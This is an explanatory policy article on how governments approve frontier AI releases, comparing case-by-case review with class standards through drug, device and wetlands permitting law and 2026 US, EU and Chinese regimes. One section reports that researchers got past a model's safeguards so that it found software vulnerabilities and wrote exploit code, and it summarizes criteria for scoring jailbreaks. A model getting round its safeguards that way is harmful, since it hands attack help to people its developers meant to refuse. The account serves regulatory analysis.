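# Case-by-Case Review or Generic Standards for Approving Frontier AI Deployments

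## What is the difference between approving each product and approving a class?

A government can control risky products before they reach the public in two basic ways. Under individual review, a regulator examines each product and decides whether its maker may release it. Under class approval, the regulator publishes a rule, and any product or developer that meets the rule's criteria may proceed without a separate decision. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews each new drug individually. The US Army Corps of Engineers uses class approval for many small construction jobs in wetlands. It issues one permit for a type of work, and builders whose work fits the description may go ahead.

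Governments now face the same choice over frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Laws define these models differently, some by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) lists four traits that such systems usually have: general-purpose function, costly research and development, both harmful and useful abilities, and risks to society at large. The harmful abilities and societal risks explain why a government might want a say before release. General-purpose function makes release decisions hard, because these models do not come to the regulator with a stated use, as drugs do.

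Carpenter and Ezell use the term "approval regulation" only for regimes in which the regulator both makes a firm test its product and uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. Many laws include only one of these powers, such as laws that require firms to report test results but base no decision on them. Combining the powers changes how firms behave. The regulator usually sets a higher standard than the firm would set for itself, so the firm tests more. A drug company also expects to seek approval for its next product, which gives it a reason to behave well with the current one.

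The clearest account of this difference comes from environmental law. *The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl, 2016) compares "specific permits", which an agency tailors to one applicant, with "general permits", which it issues for a whole category of activity before anyone applies. Under a general permit the activity is "permitted until prohibited", while under a specific permit it is "prohibited until permitted". An agency that writes a general permit must make its findings about harm, take public comment and face any court challenge at the start, after which using the permit takes little effort. An agency that issues specific permits starts with little more than a procedure and analyzes each application separately. Unlike an exemption, a general permit lets the agency attach conditions, demand information, or pull out a particular project for closer scrutiny.

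### One release under five structures

Suppose a fictional developer, Tern Labs, has finished a model called Heron 4 and plans to offer it to customers from its own servers. The regulator fully assessed the previous model, Heron 3, nine months ago. Tern's filing requirements depend on whether the regulator approves each product or a class of products.

| Structure | What Tern files | Who decides, and on what | If the regulator stays silent |
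|---|---|---|---|
| Full individual review | All test results for Heron 4, an account of its safeguards, answers to follow-up questions | The regulator, on whether Heron 4 is safe enough | Tern waits |
| Comparison with a predicate | A report on how Heron 4 differs from Heron 3, with tests of the differences | The regulator, on whether Heron 4 is as safe as Heron 3 | Tern waits |
| Published criteria, checked | Evidence on each criterion, such as a score below a set limit on a named test of help with biological weapons | The regulator, on whether the evidence meets the list | Tern waits |
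| Self-certification | A signed declaration that Heron 4 meets the criteria | Tern, unless the regulator objects | Tern releases |
| Developer licence | Nothing for Heron 4; earlier, an application about Tern's security, testing and record | The regulator, on whether Tern is fit to release models | Tern releases |

A predicate is a previously cleared product to which the regulator compares a new one. The test in US medical device law is "substantial equivalence", meaning that the new device is as safe and effective as its predicate. The AI counterpart is a reference model, a fully assessed model that justifies a less extensive review of a later one. Comparison saves the most work when the two models are very similar. But it shows only that the new model is as safe as the reference model, so if the regulator missed a fault in Heron 3, it could approve Heron 4 with the same fault.

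Checked criteria work well as a middle option when the official only compares Tern's evidence with a list. (The checker could also be an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by the government.) Biber and Ruhl warn that if the official begins to weigh how convincing the evidence is, US courts may treat each check as an individual order, with the procedures and judicial review that go with one. They add that nobody can say precisely when a check becomes an individual order. An agency therefore cannot move freely between the two approaches, because a class approval with enough case-by-case judgement may turn into individual review without anyone having chosen it.

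Environmental permitting has a procedure similar to self-certification, called the notice of intent. The applicant tells the agency what it plans to do and may proceed unless the agency acts to stop it. This works only if somebody reads the notices. Under the general permits for water pollution, any interested person can ask the regulator to require an individual permit for a particular project, but Biber and Ruhl observe that the person would have to sift through the notices regularly to learn that the project existed. Some general permits do not require even a notice, so the agency does not know who is carrying out the regulated activity.

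Under a developer licence, the regulator approves the firm rather than its products. Drug regulators focus on the molecule even more than on the firm. Bank regulators monitor the institution, and Carpenter and Ezell report that US authorities collect hundreds if not thousands of indicators on each bank every quarter. Monitoring the firm is appealing where products change faster than the firms that make them, but it covers only the firm that holds the licence. A separate company that builds a medical service on Heron 4 may add its own safeguards or configure the model badly, and the regulator learns little about that company by assessing Tern.

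Any of the five can be combined with post-release monitoring, meaning incident reports, inspections and withdrawal powers that apply once a product is on the market. US drug law began with such monitoring, when the 1906 Pure Food and Drugs Act let the government inspect and remove drugs already on sale. Review before marketing came in the 1930s, and the duty to prove effectiveness followed in 1962.

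### When it pays to settle the question in advance

Lawyers distinguish a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, from a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treats the difference as one of timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a court decides what a standard requires afterwards, when it applies the standard to what somebody did. Rules take more work to write, but standards take more work each time someone has to figure out what they require. The choice therefore depends largely on how often the same kind of case comes up, because the work of writing a rule is done once for all of them.

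The same logic applies to approvals. Let F be the cost of writing the criteria, c the cost of checking one release against them, and r the cost of reviewing one release from scratch. Over n releases, using criteria is cheaper when F + nc < nr, or n > F / (r − c). With invented figures of $20 million to write the criteria, $200,000 for a check and $2 million for a full review, criteria are cheaper from the twelfth release onward.

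The weak point in that sum is n, which can count only the releases that arrive before the criteria go out of date. If a test for dangerous abilities is useful for one year, the regulator pays much of F again every year and can spread it over only that year's releases. Frontier AI has both frequent releases, which strengthen the case for published criteria, and rapid technical change, which weakens it.

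Individual review also differs from Kaplow's standards in its timing. A driver subject to a standard acts first and learns later whether a court agrees, while a developer under individual review must wait for a decision before acting, so uncertainty causes delay. Kaplow also separates timing from complexity, since a law can settle its content in advance and still be intricate. This somewhat weakens a common complaint about published criteria, that they catch harmless products and miss dangerous ones. The complaint is often about a list of criteria that is too short, and a longer list would fit better but raise F.

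Biber and Ruhl begin with how much harm an activity can do and how much its instances differ. They recommend general permits where both are low, specific permits where both are high, and something in between where only one is high. Tailoring a decision to the case justifies its cost only if it can prevent a good deal of harm or secure a good deal of benefit, and if the cases differ. They take the test from the US Clean Water Act, which allows general permits for filling wetlands only when the harm is low both in each instance and in total. The condition on total harm matters because that harm is easy to overlook when each filing looks minor.

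Biber and Ruhl then list reasons to depart from the starting point. Individual permits carry fixed costs that burden small firms most and favour incumbents who already know the process. The agency may not need new information about each case, or the paperwork may overwhelm it. They advise against relying on just one such reason to move toward general permits, especially if that reason is political resistance.

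For frontier models the potential harm is high, which rules out the pure general permit as a starting point. Variety depends on the release. A minor update to Heron 4 closely resembles the existing model, so on this test it belongs somewhere in the middle of the range. The first model that can plan and run laboratory experiments without supervision resembles nothing the regulator has seen, and it belongs under individual review. The test therefore gives little support to a single structure for all releases. One standard argument for general permits is also weaker here than for wetlands, because general permits save the most where a great many people do the same thing, and few companies build frontier models. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that a small number of firms is part of what makes individual approval workable. The burden on an AI regulator would come from how often each firm releases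 models.

Sapp, Lipscomb and Burdette (2016), in *General Permits*, accept Biber and Ruhl's conclusion in principle but argue that agencies such as the Army Corps of Engineers often abuse general permits. Legal Planet's *of pipelines protests and general permits* (2016) explains that a general permit makes sense for an electric line to a new housing development, with one pole in a wetland, but is much harder to defend for an oil pipeline hundreds of miles long. Biber and Ruhl concede that political pressure can lead an agency to use general permits to quietly lower its standards. How well class approval works therefore depends almost entirely on the eligibility criteria, the conditions that decide who may use it.

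### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator can err by approving a harmful product or by holding back a safe one. The statistical labels "Type I" and "Type II" are little help here, because scholars of drug approval disagree about which is which.

Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, argue that the FDA puts far too much weight on the mistake of approving a harmful drug. They count each life a drug saves as 1 and each death it causes as w. A patient who simply wants to survive should set w at 1. Suppose a drug would save 30 patients in every 10,000 and kill 10. A regulator that set w at 1 would approve it, but one that set w at 4 would count the deaths as 40 and refuse it, so 20 more people in every 10,000 would die than if it had approved the drug.

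Blame is a large part of their explanation. When an approved drug kills someone, the family can often identify the drug and the agency that approved it, but usually no one can identify the individual patients who would have lived if a drug still under review had been available. Some regulators agree with the criticism. BioCentury's *EMA officials say regulators may be too risk averse* reports that current and former European and British drug officials think agencies trying to avoid highly publicized harms can become too cautious and neglect what patients lose when a drug stays off the market.

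However, the pressure to be cautious varies. Forrest, Lodge and colleagues (2026) reviewed the empirical studies in *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* and found that media attention and wealthy patient groups are associated with faster reviews, apparently because they make delay embarrassing too. Deadlines have a similar effect, but drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely to need serious safety warnings or withdrawal later. The evidence is thin, since the review found only fifteen studies, eight of them from two research programmes, and most measured the speed of decisions rather than their quality. It suggests that regulators tend to fear the visible mistake more, but that organized pressure can offset this. AI developers are rich and vocal, so an AI regulator would probably face complaints about delay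 sooner than the FDA did.

A mistake in a class standard can affect more models than a mistake in an individual review, which affects only one. A bad criterion allows the release of every model that satisfies it until the regulator changes the rule, and in US law revoking a general permit can itself require public notice and comment.

### Releases that nobody can take back

Viscusi and Zeckhauser also argue that a regulator choosing between two risks of the same expected size should prefer the more uncertain one, because it can learn from experience. But learning is useful only if someone can act on it. A drug regulator can change a drug's label or order it off the market, and a developer can do something similar with a model on its own servers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists the options as monitoring use, limiting or revoking access, updating the safeguards,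 and shutting the model down. Theft is the main gap, because the developer can't apply any of these measures to a stolen copy.

Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anybody can download. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains that a model's weights are the numbers that define its behaviour. Every control on the MAIAM list fails for a downloaded copy. Its new owner can retrain it, strip out its safety features and pass it on without the developer's knowledge. Even retraining on harmless data can weaken the safeguards by accident. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the scientific evidence, treats such releases as irreversible and adds that small increases in risk from successive releases can build up.

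In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that a developer can open a closed model later but can't undo the release of an open one. They conclude that the test thresholds that trigger extra precautions should be more conservative for open models. They also argue that openness has real benefits, since outsiders can audit an open model, hospitals can run it without sending patient data elsewhere, and speakers of neglected languages can adapt it. They expect misuse at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced actors, because the largest models need substantial computing power to run and retrain.

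If Tern published Heron 4's weights, two of the options in the table would work differently. Under self-certification, the regulator could still object, but an objection made after the weights had been downloaded would not recover them. Under a developer licence, the regulator could withdraw the licence, which would stop Tern's next model but leave Heron 4 in circulation. Even a full individual review could overlook this risk if it covered only the hosted service, because Tern could publish the weights a month later. An approval would have to specify the form of release as well as the model.

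## How are new frontier models vetted now?

No US federal law requires developers to get approval before releasing an AI model. But in 2026 the federal government set up a voluntary testing programme, forced one company to take two models offline, and asked another to delay a release while officials tested it. Companies, outside critics and the White House disagree about whether this amounts to an approval system. The European Union and three US states rely on standing duties instead, and China requires a government decision before a public AI service can launch.

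### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a voluntary process:

1. Federal agencies build a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models score high enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
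2. A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development meets that definition.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get early access so that they can strengthen the cyber defences of critical infrastructure.

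The 30 days run before the release to partners, which comes before the public release. An unsigned draft had allowed 90 days instead of 30, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. The order doesn't specify how long partners have the model before the public does. The process also has no formal end, because the order doesn't require an official to approve or reject the release.

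Step 1 looks like part of a class approval, since one threshold applies to every model. But the benchmark is classified, so an AI developer has to ask whether its model qualifies, whereas a builder can work this out for a project by reading a wetlands permit. All the later steps are done separately for each model.

The benchmark measures only cyber abilities. As worded, the order would not cover a model that gave dangerous help with biology but was mediocre at hacking. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points to other possible gaps: major developers might decline to take part, the agencies might draw the criteria too narrowly, or the review might be too short to find the risks. It adds that the order relies on existing budgets, which leaves unclear how the government will pay for some of the new work. A government store of sensitive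 model details could also attract spies and criminals.

Section 3 of the order ends with a disclaimer that nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. Nobody can therefore use section 3 as the legal basis for a licence, but the disclaimer does not forbid an agency to restrict a model under another law, and section 5 leaves the agencies' existing powers intact. These include the Commerce Department's power over exports, which the department used ten days later.

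### How Fable 5 went offline and came back

The AI company Anthropic released two models on 9 June. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards. Mythos 5 uses the same underlying model but has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive covering Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Export law controls who may receive a technology, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm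 Greenberg Traurig, describes this as the first known US use of export control powers of its kind.

The government acted on a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit.

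This is close to the argument a manufacturer makes under a predicate system, that its new product adds no danger beyond what is already on sale. The argument may well be correct, but Anthropic has an obvious interest in making it. The company also says the directive gave no specific details of the security concern, so outsiders can't compare Anthropic's detailed defence with an equally detailed account of the concern.

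Anthropic says it worked with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private firms in the weeks before launching Fable 5, and that they and its own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards. The US government still pulled the model three days after launch. Voluntary testing gave Anthropic none of the security that formal approval usually brings, because no official had committed to a finding that the model was safe enough.

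On 26 June the Commerce Department let a selected group of US organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects dangerous requests, which the company reports blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Anthropic says the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

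The Commerce Department attached conditions to the release. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that the department's letter cites Anthropic's promises to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on release protocols for current and future models. The department reserved the right to restore the licensing requirement if Anthropic did not meet these commitments or circumstances changed. A decision about two models thus became partly a decision about the company. The outcome resembles a developer licence in some ways, but there is no published rule for how other developers could get the same treatment.

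In its June statement, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". But it objected that a narrow flaw should not lead to a recall, because perfect resistance to such tricks is probably impossible and the same standard would halt nearly every new release.

The company then began drafting a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score each "jailbreak", a technique for getting around a model's safeguards, on four criteria:

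- how far the technique takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available
- how many different kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily somebody could find out about it

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion. A published scale would at least have given the two sides something definite to argue about, though the regulated companies would have drafted it.

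### GPT-5.6 and the argument over permission

While Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. An unnamed source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. The source also said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

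OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened a limited preview of three models: Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) adds that the administration was to approve the preview customers case by case, on unclear criteria. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that the company limited the launch at the government's request and does not want such a process to become "the long-term default".

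According to the same announcement, Sol stayed below the "Critical" level for cyber on OpenAI's own scale for dangerous abilities. It found bugs in the web browsers Chromium and Firefox but did not build a complete working attack on its own. If the government had published that level as its threshold for approval, OpenAI could have released Sol straight to the public. However, OpenAI cautions that benchmark thresholds can't capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools, and gives that uncertainty as a reason for a phased release.

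A more fine-grained rule might have treated the three models differently. OpenAI describes Terra as roughly as good as GPT-5.5, which was already public, so a comparison with GPT-5.5 might have led to Terra's release sooner. But OpenAI also reports strong gains for all three models on a test of cyber abilities, which a reviewer could reasonably have wanted to examine first.

On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that CAISI had run additional tests and that OpenAI had sent technical experts to Washington to answer officials' questions. OpenAI set the public launch for 9 July, thirteen days after the preview began. A White House official rejected the "green light" description, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about the timing and scope of a release "rest entirely with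 the companies".

One critic, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, describes the current system as de facto licensing. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), had warned in June that the review windows and the "trusted partners" tier could become requirements that companies feel bound to meet. Accounts also differ on whether the government required the preview. OpenAI describes a request, while *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a commentary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls the preview "government-mandated".

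The White House has the stronger legal argument, because nobody has produced an order compelling OpenAI to wait and the executive order creates no licence. But the critics have a strong case in practice, because OpenAI received its request while its main rival's best models were offline on the government's instructions. Carpenter and Ezell say approval regulation requires the power to make firms test their products and the power to decide whether they may proceed. The US government has no general power to make firms test AI models, but export controls give it something like the second power, and it showed in June that it would use it. The dispute would be clearer if a company declined a review and released a covered model anyway, showing whether the government would respond with a directive. That did not happen in either episode.

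For a developer, the federal system in mid-2026 was closest to individual review, but it lacked the features that make such review predictable: a published standard, a deadline for an answer and a written decision that the government would have to defend.

### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The executive order gave the agencies 60 days to design a better process, and they met the 1 August deadline. On 3 August, a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but did not describe its contents, CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Officials previewed the framework for selected companies on 4 August.

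Most of what the public knows comes from unnamed people who attended the meetings or heard about them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reports that open-weight models are exempt, and notes that they do not yet match the best US closed models. The exemption may not last. According to *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026), officials told companies at the meeting that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models.

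Exempting open models as a class is odd, because their release cannot be undone. The exemption makes sense only while open models stay well behind the frontier, and a rule based on capability would have handled that without mentioning openness, since open models would need review only if they exceeded the threshold.

Only participating companies receive the details of the framework, Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The public and much of the industry still did not know the thresholds or the list of trusted partners, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). In September, more than 25 organizations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the document. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that they argued secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories,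 because smaller and open-source developers were mostly absent from the preview. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner listed the models it covers and the sharing of models with foreign governments among the open questions. No report of its release had appeared by early December.

The government has a good reason to keep the benchmark itself secret. Developers could train a model to score just under a known threshold, and a list of the skills that worry the NSA would interest attackers. These risks do not explain why the government should withhold the definition of a covered model, the time limits or the method of choosing partners. A private framework also lacks the public comment and possible court challenge that come with a general permit.

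Secrecy also makes later releases hard to interpret. On 1 September Anthropic made Fable 5.1 generally available and kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). That is equally consistent with a framework that was working smoothly and with Anthropic simply keeping the two-tier arrangement it used in June. The same uncertainty applies to OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Fable 5.2, which followed in the autumn. Without public designations, outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA classed any of these as covered models, or how long officials had them before release.

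Meanwhile the White House has turned towards overseeing companies. In late September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, based on internal controls and independent audits. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, presents it as a decision to stay with self-regulation. The deadlines followed in December. By December 31st each company is to form a team that monitors model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By the end of January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place, and it will aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

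Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that all of this remains voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The arrangements cover the same subjects as a developer licence would, but developers hold no licence that could be revoked.

### Duties without prior approval

Other governments put the moment of decision elsewhere.

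| Regime | What the developer does before release | Must it wait for the government? | Nearest structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal framework | Offers covered models for testing | Not by law, but OpenAI did | Individual review with no formal decision |
| California, New York, Illinois | Publishes a safety framework | No | Self-certification against the developer's own criteria |
| EU, most capable models | Tests the model, assesses and reduces its risks, documents the results | No | Self-certification with strong powers afterwards |
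| China, filing | Tests the service against a published standard and submits the results | Yes | Individual review against published criteria |
| China, registration | Registers an application built on a filed model | Yes, for a lighter check | Checked criteria that rest on the earlier filing |

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers, defined by training compute and revenue, to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. A developer has 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report risks.

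New York's RAISE Act follows the same plan from January 2027 but allows only 72 hours for incident reports. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and goes further. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028.

None of the three states decides whether a model may go on sale. Their laws don't quite fit class approval either, because under a general permit the government writes the criteria, while here each developer writes its own. A firm that writes vague standards will easily meet them. The laws add publicity and a legal penalty for developers that break their published commitments, but both depend on a framework specific enough for someone to notice a breach.

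The European Union sets more of the requirements itself. Its AI Act requires everyone who offers a general-purpose model to, among other things, keep technical documentation and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk", a category that the Act ties mainly to training compute, must also notify the European Commission, test the model (including by attacking it), assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

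A voluntary code of practice sets out the details. Developers who sign it agree to send the EU's AI Office a safety report on each such model by the time it goes on the market, with less work required for a model that closely resembles one they have already assessed. The AI Office does not have to approve the report before the model is released, so the fictional Tern Labs could send in its report on Heron 4 in the morning and release the model in Paris that afternoon.

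After a model is released, the Commission can demand information, run its own evaluation, require the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall the model. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. So the EU, like the US government in June, can take a released model off the market, but the AI Act sets out in advance the developer's duties and the procedure the Commission must follow.

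### Filing and registration in China

China's rules do make the public wait. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, a service that could influence public opinion or mobilize people must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China. In practice this takes in most chatbots for the general public. The word "filing" suggests a form dropped into a tray, but the procedure works much more like an approval:

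1. The developer tests its own service against a published security standard.
2. It submits the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration, together with material such as its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and its rules for labelling training data.
3. The provincial office examines the material and tests the service.
4. The national office reviews the case and, if satisfied, adds the service to its public list.

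The standard is unusually concrete. The 2024 version, which preceded a national standard that took effect in November 2025, lists 31 risks and calls for at least 2,000 test questions. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The service must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The second limit stops a developer from passing with a chatbot that refuses nearly everything. Developers can run all these tests themselves and know roughly how their service would score, which nobody outside the process can do with the NSA's benchmark.

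An application that only calls a model somebody else has already filed goes through a simpler process called registration, which the provincial office handles. Every product built on that model relies largely on the model's own full assessment. This saves effort, but it assumes that the application doesn't change the model's behaviour much, which may not hold when a company adds its own data, instructions and tools.

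The Cyberspace Administration counted 302 filed services and 105 registered applications at the end of 2024. By 1 November 2025 those totals had reached 611 and 306, with an average of about 31 new filings a month. Case-by-case review can therefore handle many products when officials have a fixed checklist and provincial offices share the work. The comparison with frontier models is limited because much of the Chinese standard concerns what a chatbot says, including whether it says anything politically forbidden. Sampling a few thousand answers is a reasonable way to check for that. Testing whether a model can break into a bank's network takes longer and gives a less certain answer, because the model may succeed only with the right tools and a persistent user.

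## How does approval by comparison let standards drift?

Anthropic defended Fable 5 partly by comparing it with weaker models already on sale. US medical device law has relied on similar comparisons since 1976, under its substantial equivalence test. The method saves a lot of testing, but each comparison covers only one step. After enough steps, a device may have little in common with the last one that anybody tested thoroughly, even if every comparison was reasonable.

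### Three routes to market

The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 sorted devices into three classes by risk. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) gives toothbrushes as an example of class I (low risk) and infusion pumps as an example of class II (moderate risk). Class III contains high-risk devices and those awaiting proper classification. Most class I devices and some class II devices need no review before sale. The rest take one of three routes.

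| Route | Which devices | What the maker must show | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premarket approval (PMA) | Class III | The device itself is safe and effective | Clinical data |
| De Novo | New types of low or moderate risk, with no predicate | The FDA's controls are enough to make this type of device safe and effective | Laboratory tests, often with clinical data |
| 510(k) clearance | Mostly class II | The device is substantially equivalent to a predicate | A comparison, usually with laboratory tests; clinical data only if the FDA asks |

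Premarket approval is the full form of individual review, but it is less demanding than many patients assume. Rita Redberg, who co-wrote the hip study, told UCSF (2013) that even this route does not always involve randomized trials.

De Novo is for devices that are new but not especially dangerous. When the FDA accepts one, it sets "special controls", such as particular tests or warnings, for every later device of that type. The accepted device can then serve as a predicate. PolicyRisk's *FDA Gives Radiology Detection Software a Regulatory Middle Ground* describes this for software that helps radiologists detect and diagnose disease. Makers of similar products can now use the easier 510(k) route.

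The 510(k) route takes its name from a section of the statute. The manufacturer notifies the FDA at least 90 days before it plans to start selling, and must then wait for an order that finds the device substantially equivalent. The FDA's *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification* (2023) sets out the test, which works in this order:

1. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate.
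2. If it also has the same technological characteristics, it is equivalent.
3. If its technology differs, the differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness.
4. The data must then show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

Nearly all medical AI goes through this test. The software company IntuitionLabs counted 1,553 entries on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices that came through 510(k), against 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval. Clinical evidence for these devices is scarce. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covered 691 devices cleared up to 2023 and found details of a study for only 368, and six of those studies were randomized trials.

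### How one clearance supports the next

The law allows three kinds of predicate: a device that was legally on sale before 28 May 1976, a device that the FDA has moved from class III to a lower class, and a device that the FDA has already found substantially equivalent to another device. The third kind makes chains of clearances lawful, because each newly cleared device can serve as a predicate for the next.

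The oldest predicates never had to pass a safety test. Before 1976, US device regulation covered only misbranding and hygienic manufacture, according to *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* (Zargar and Carr, 2018). Congress let devices already on the market stay on sale and allowed new ones to enter by comparison with them. A device cleared today may therefore trace back, through a series of accurate comparisons, to a product nobody had properly assessed.

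Few devices stop being valid predicates. The law excludes a device only if the FDA took it off the market or a court found it misbranded or adulterated. A voluntary recall does not disqualify a device, and Zargar and Carr note that most recalls are voluntary. So if a manufacturer voluntarily withdraws an implant because it is failing in patients, a competitor can still cite it as a predicate.

The applicant also chooses the predicate. If ten older devices are valid predicates and one is worse than the rest, a new device only needs to match that one. Improvements elsewhere in the market don't raise the legal minimum unless the FDA removes the weakest predicates.

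A few comparisons can link products with very different uses. Hines, Lurie and colleagues (2010), in *Left to Their Own Devices*, traced a test that the FDA cleared in 2008 to identify where a patient's cancer began. Its predicate, the earlier product it was compared with, was software from 2005 that helped to diagnose autoimmune disease. The predicate for that software was a 1995 system for detecting illegal drugs. All three used a computer to compare a sample with a database, but a doctor can't learn from a drug test how often a cancer test will be wrong. Hines and colleagues use the term "predicate creep" for the drift that results when small differences accumulate over several comparisons.

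### The arithmetic of small steps

Suppose each new device may be up to 5% riskier than its predicate. After n steps, the risk can reach 1.05ⁿ times the original, which is 28% higher after five steps, 63% higher after ten and about 108% higher after fifteen. If the regulator instead applied the 5% limit relative to the first device, the total increase could not exceed 5% after any number of steps.

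The law requires a new device to be as safe as its predicate, so it doesn't grant a 5% allowance. The allowance arises because a comparison can't rule out a difference that is too small for it to detect. For example, suppose surgeons have to replace an implant in 3% of patients within five years. A trial with conventional error rates (a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference) would need about 208,000 patients in each group to detect a rise to 3.15%, and no manufacturer runs a trial that large for a 510(k).

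After fifteen steps, the replacement rate would be about 6.2%. By the same formula, a trial could detect the difference between that rate and 3% with about 660 patients in each group. Comparison with the first device is therefore stricter and much easier to carry out, as long as good records of that device exist.

Fifteen full steps in the wrong direction is a worst case. If each new device were 5% safer than its predicate, fifteen steps would cut the risk by more than half. Manufacturers have commercial reasons to improve their products, and many do. But approval by comparison doesn't preserve those gains, because a later applicant can compare its device with an older, less safe predicate.

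### Tracing the family trees

Researchers have reconstructed several real chains from FDA records. The best known ends in the DePuy ASR XL, a hip implant in which a metal ball moves inside a metal cup. The FDA cleared it in July 2008 without a clinical study. Ardaugh and colleagues used the FDA's database and freedom of information requests to trace its ancestry through 95 devices over more than fifty years. The metal-on-metal design came from three hips from before 1976. Surgeons had stopped using all three long before 2008 because patients needed repeat operations much more often than with other hips.

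DePuy's application focused on three features: a porous surface that bone could grow into, metal-on-metal contact, and an unusually large ball. No single predicate had all three, so the company matched the features to different predicates, a practice called "split predicates". Some predicates for the large ball were partial hip replacements, where the metal moves against the patient's cartilage instead of a metal cup. Each feature had a precedent, but nobody had tested the combination in patients.

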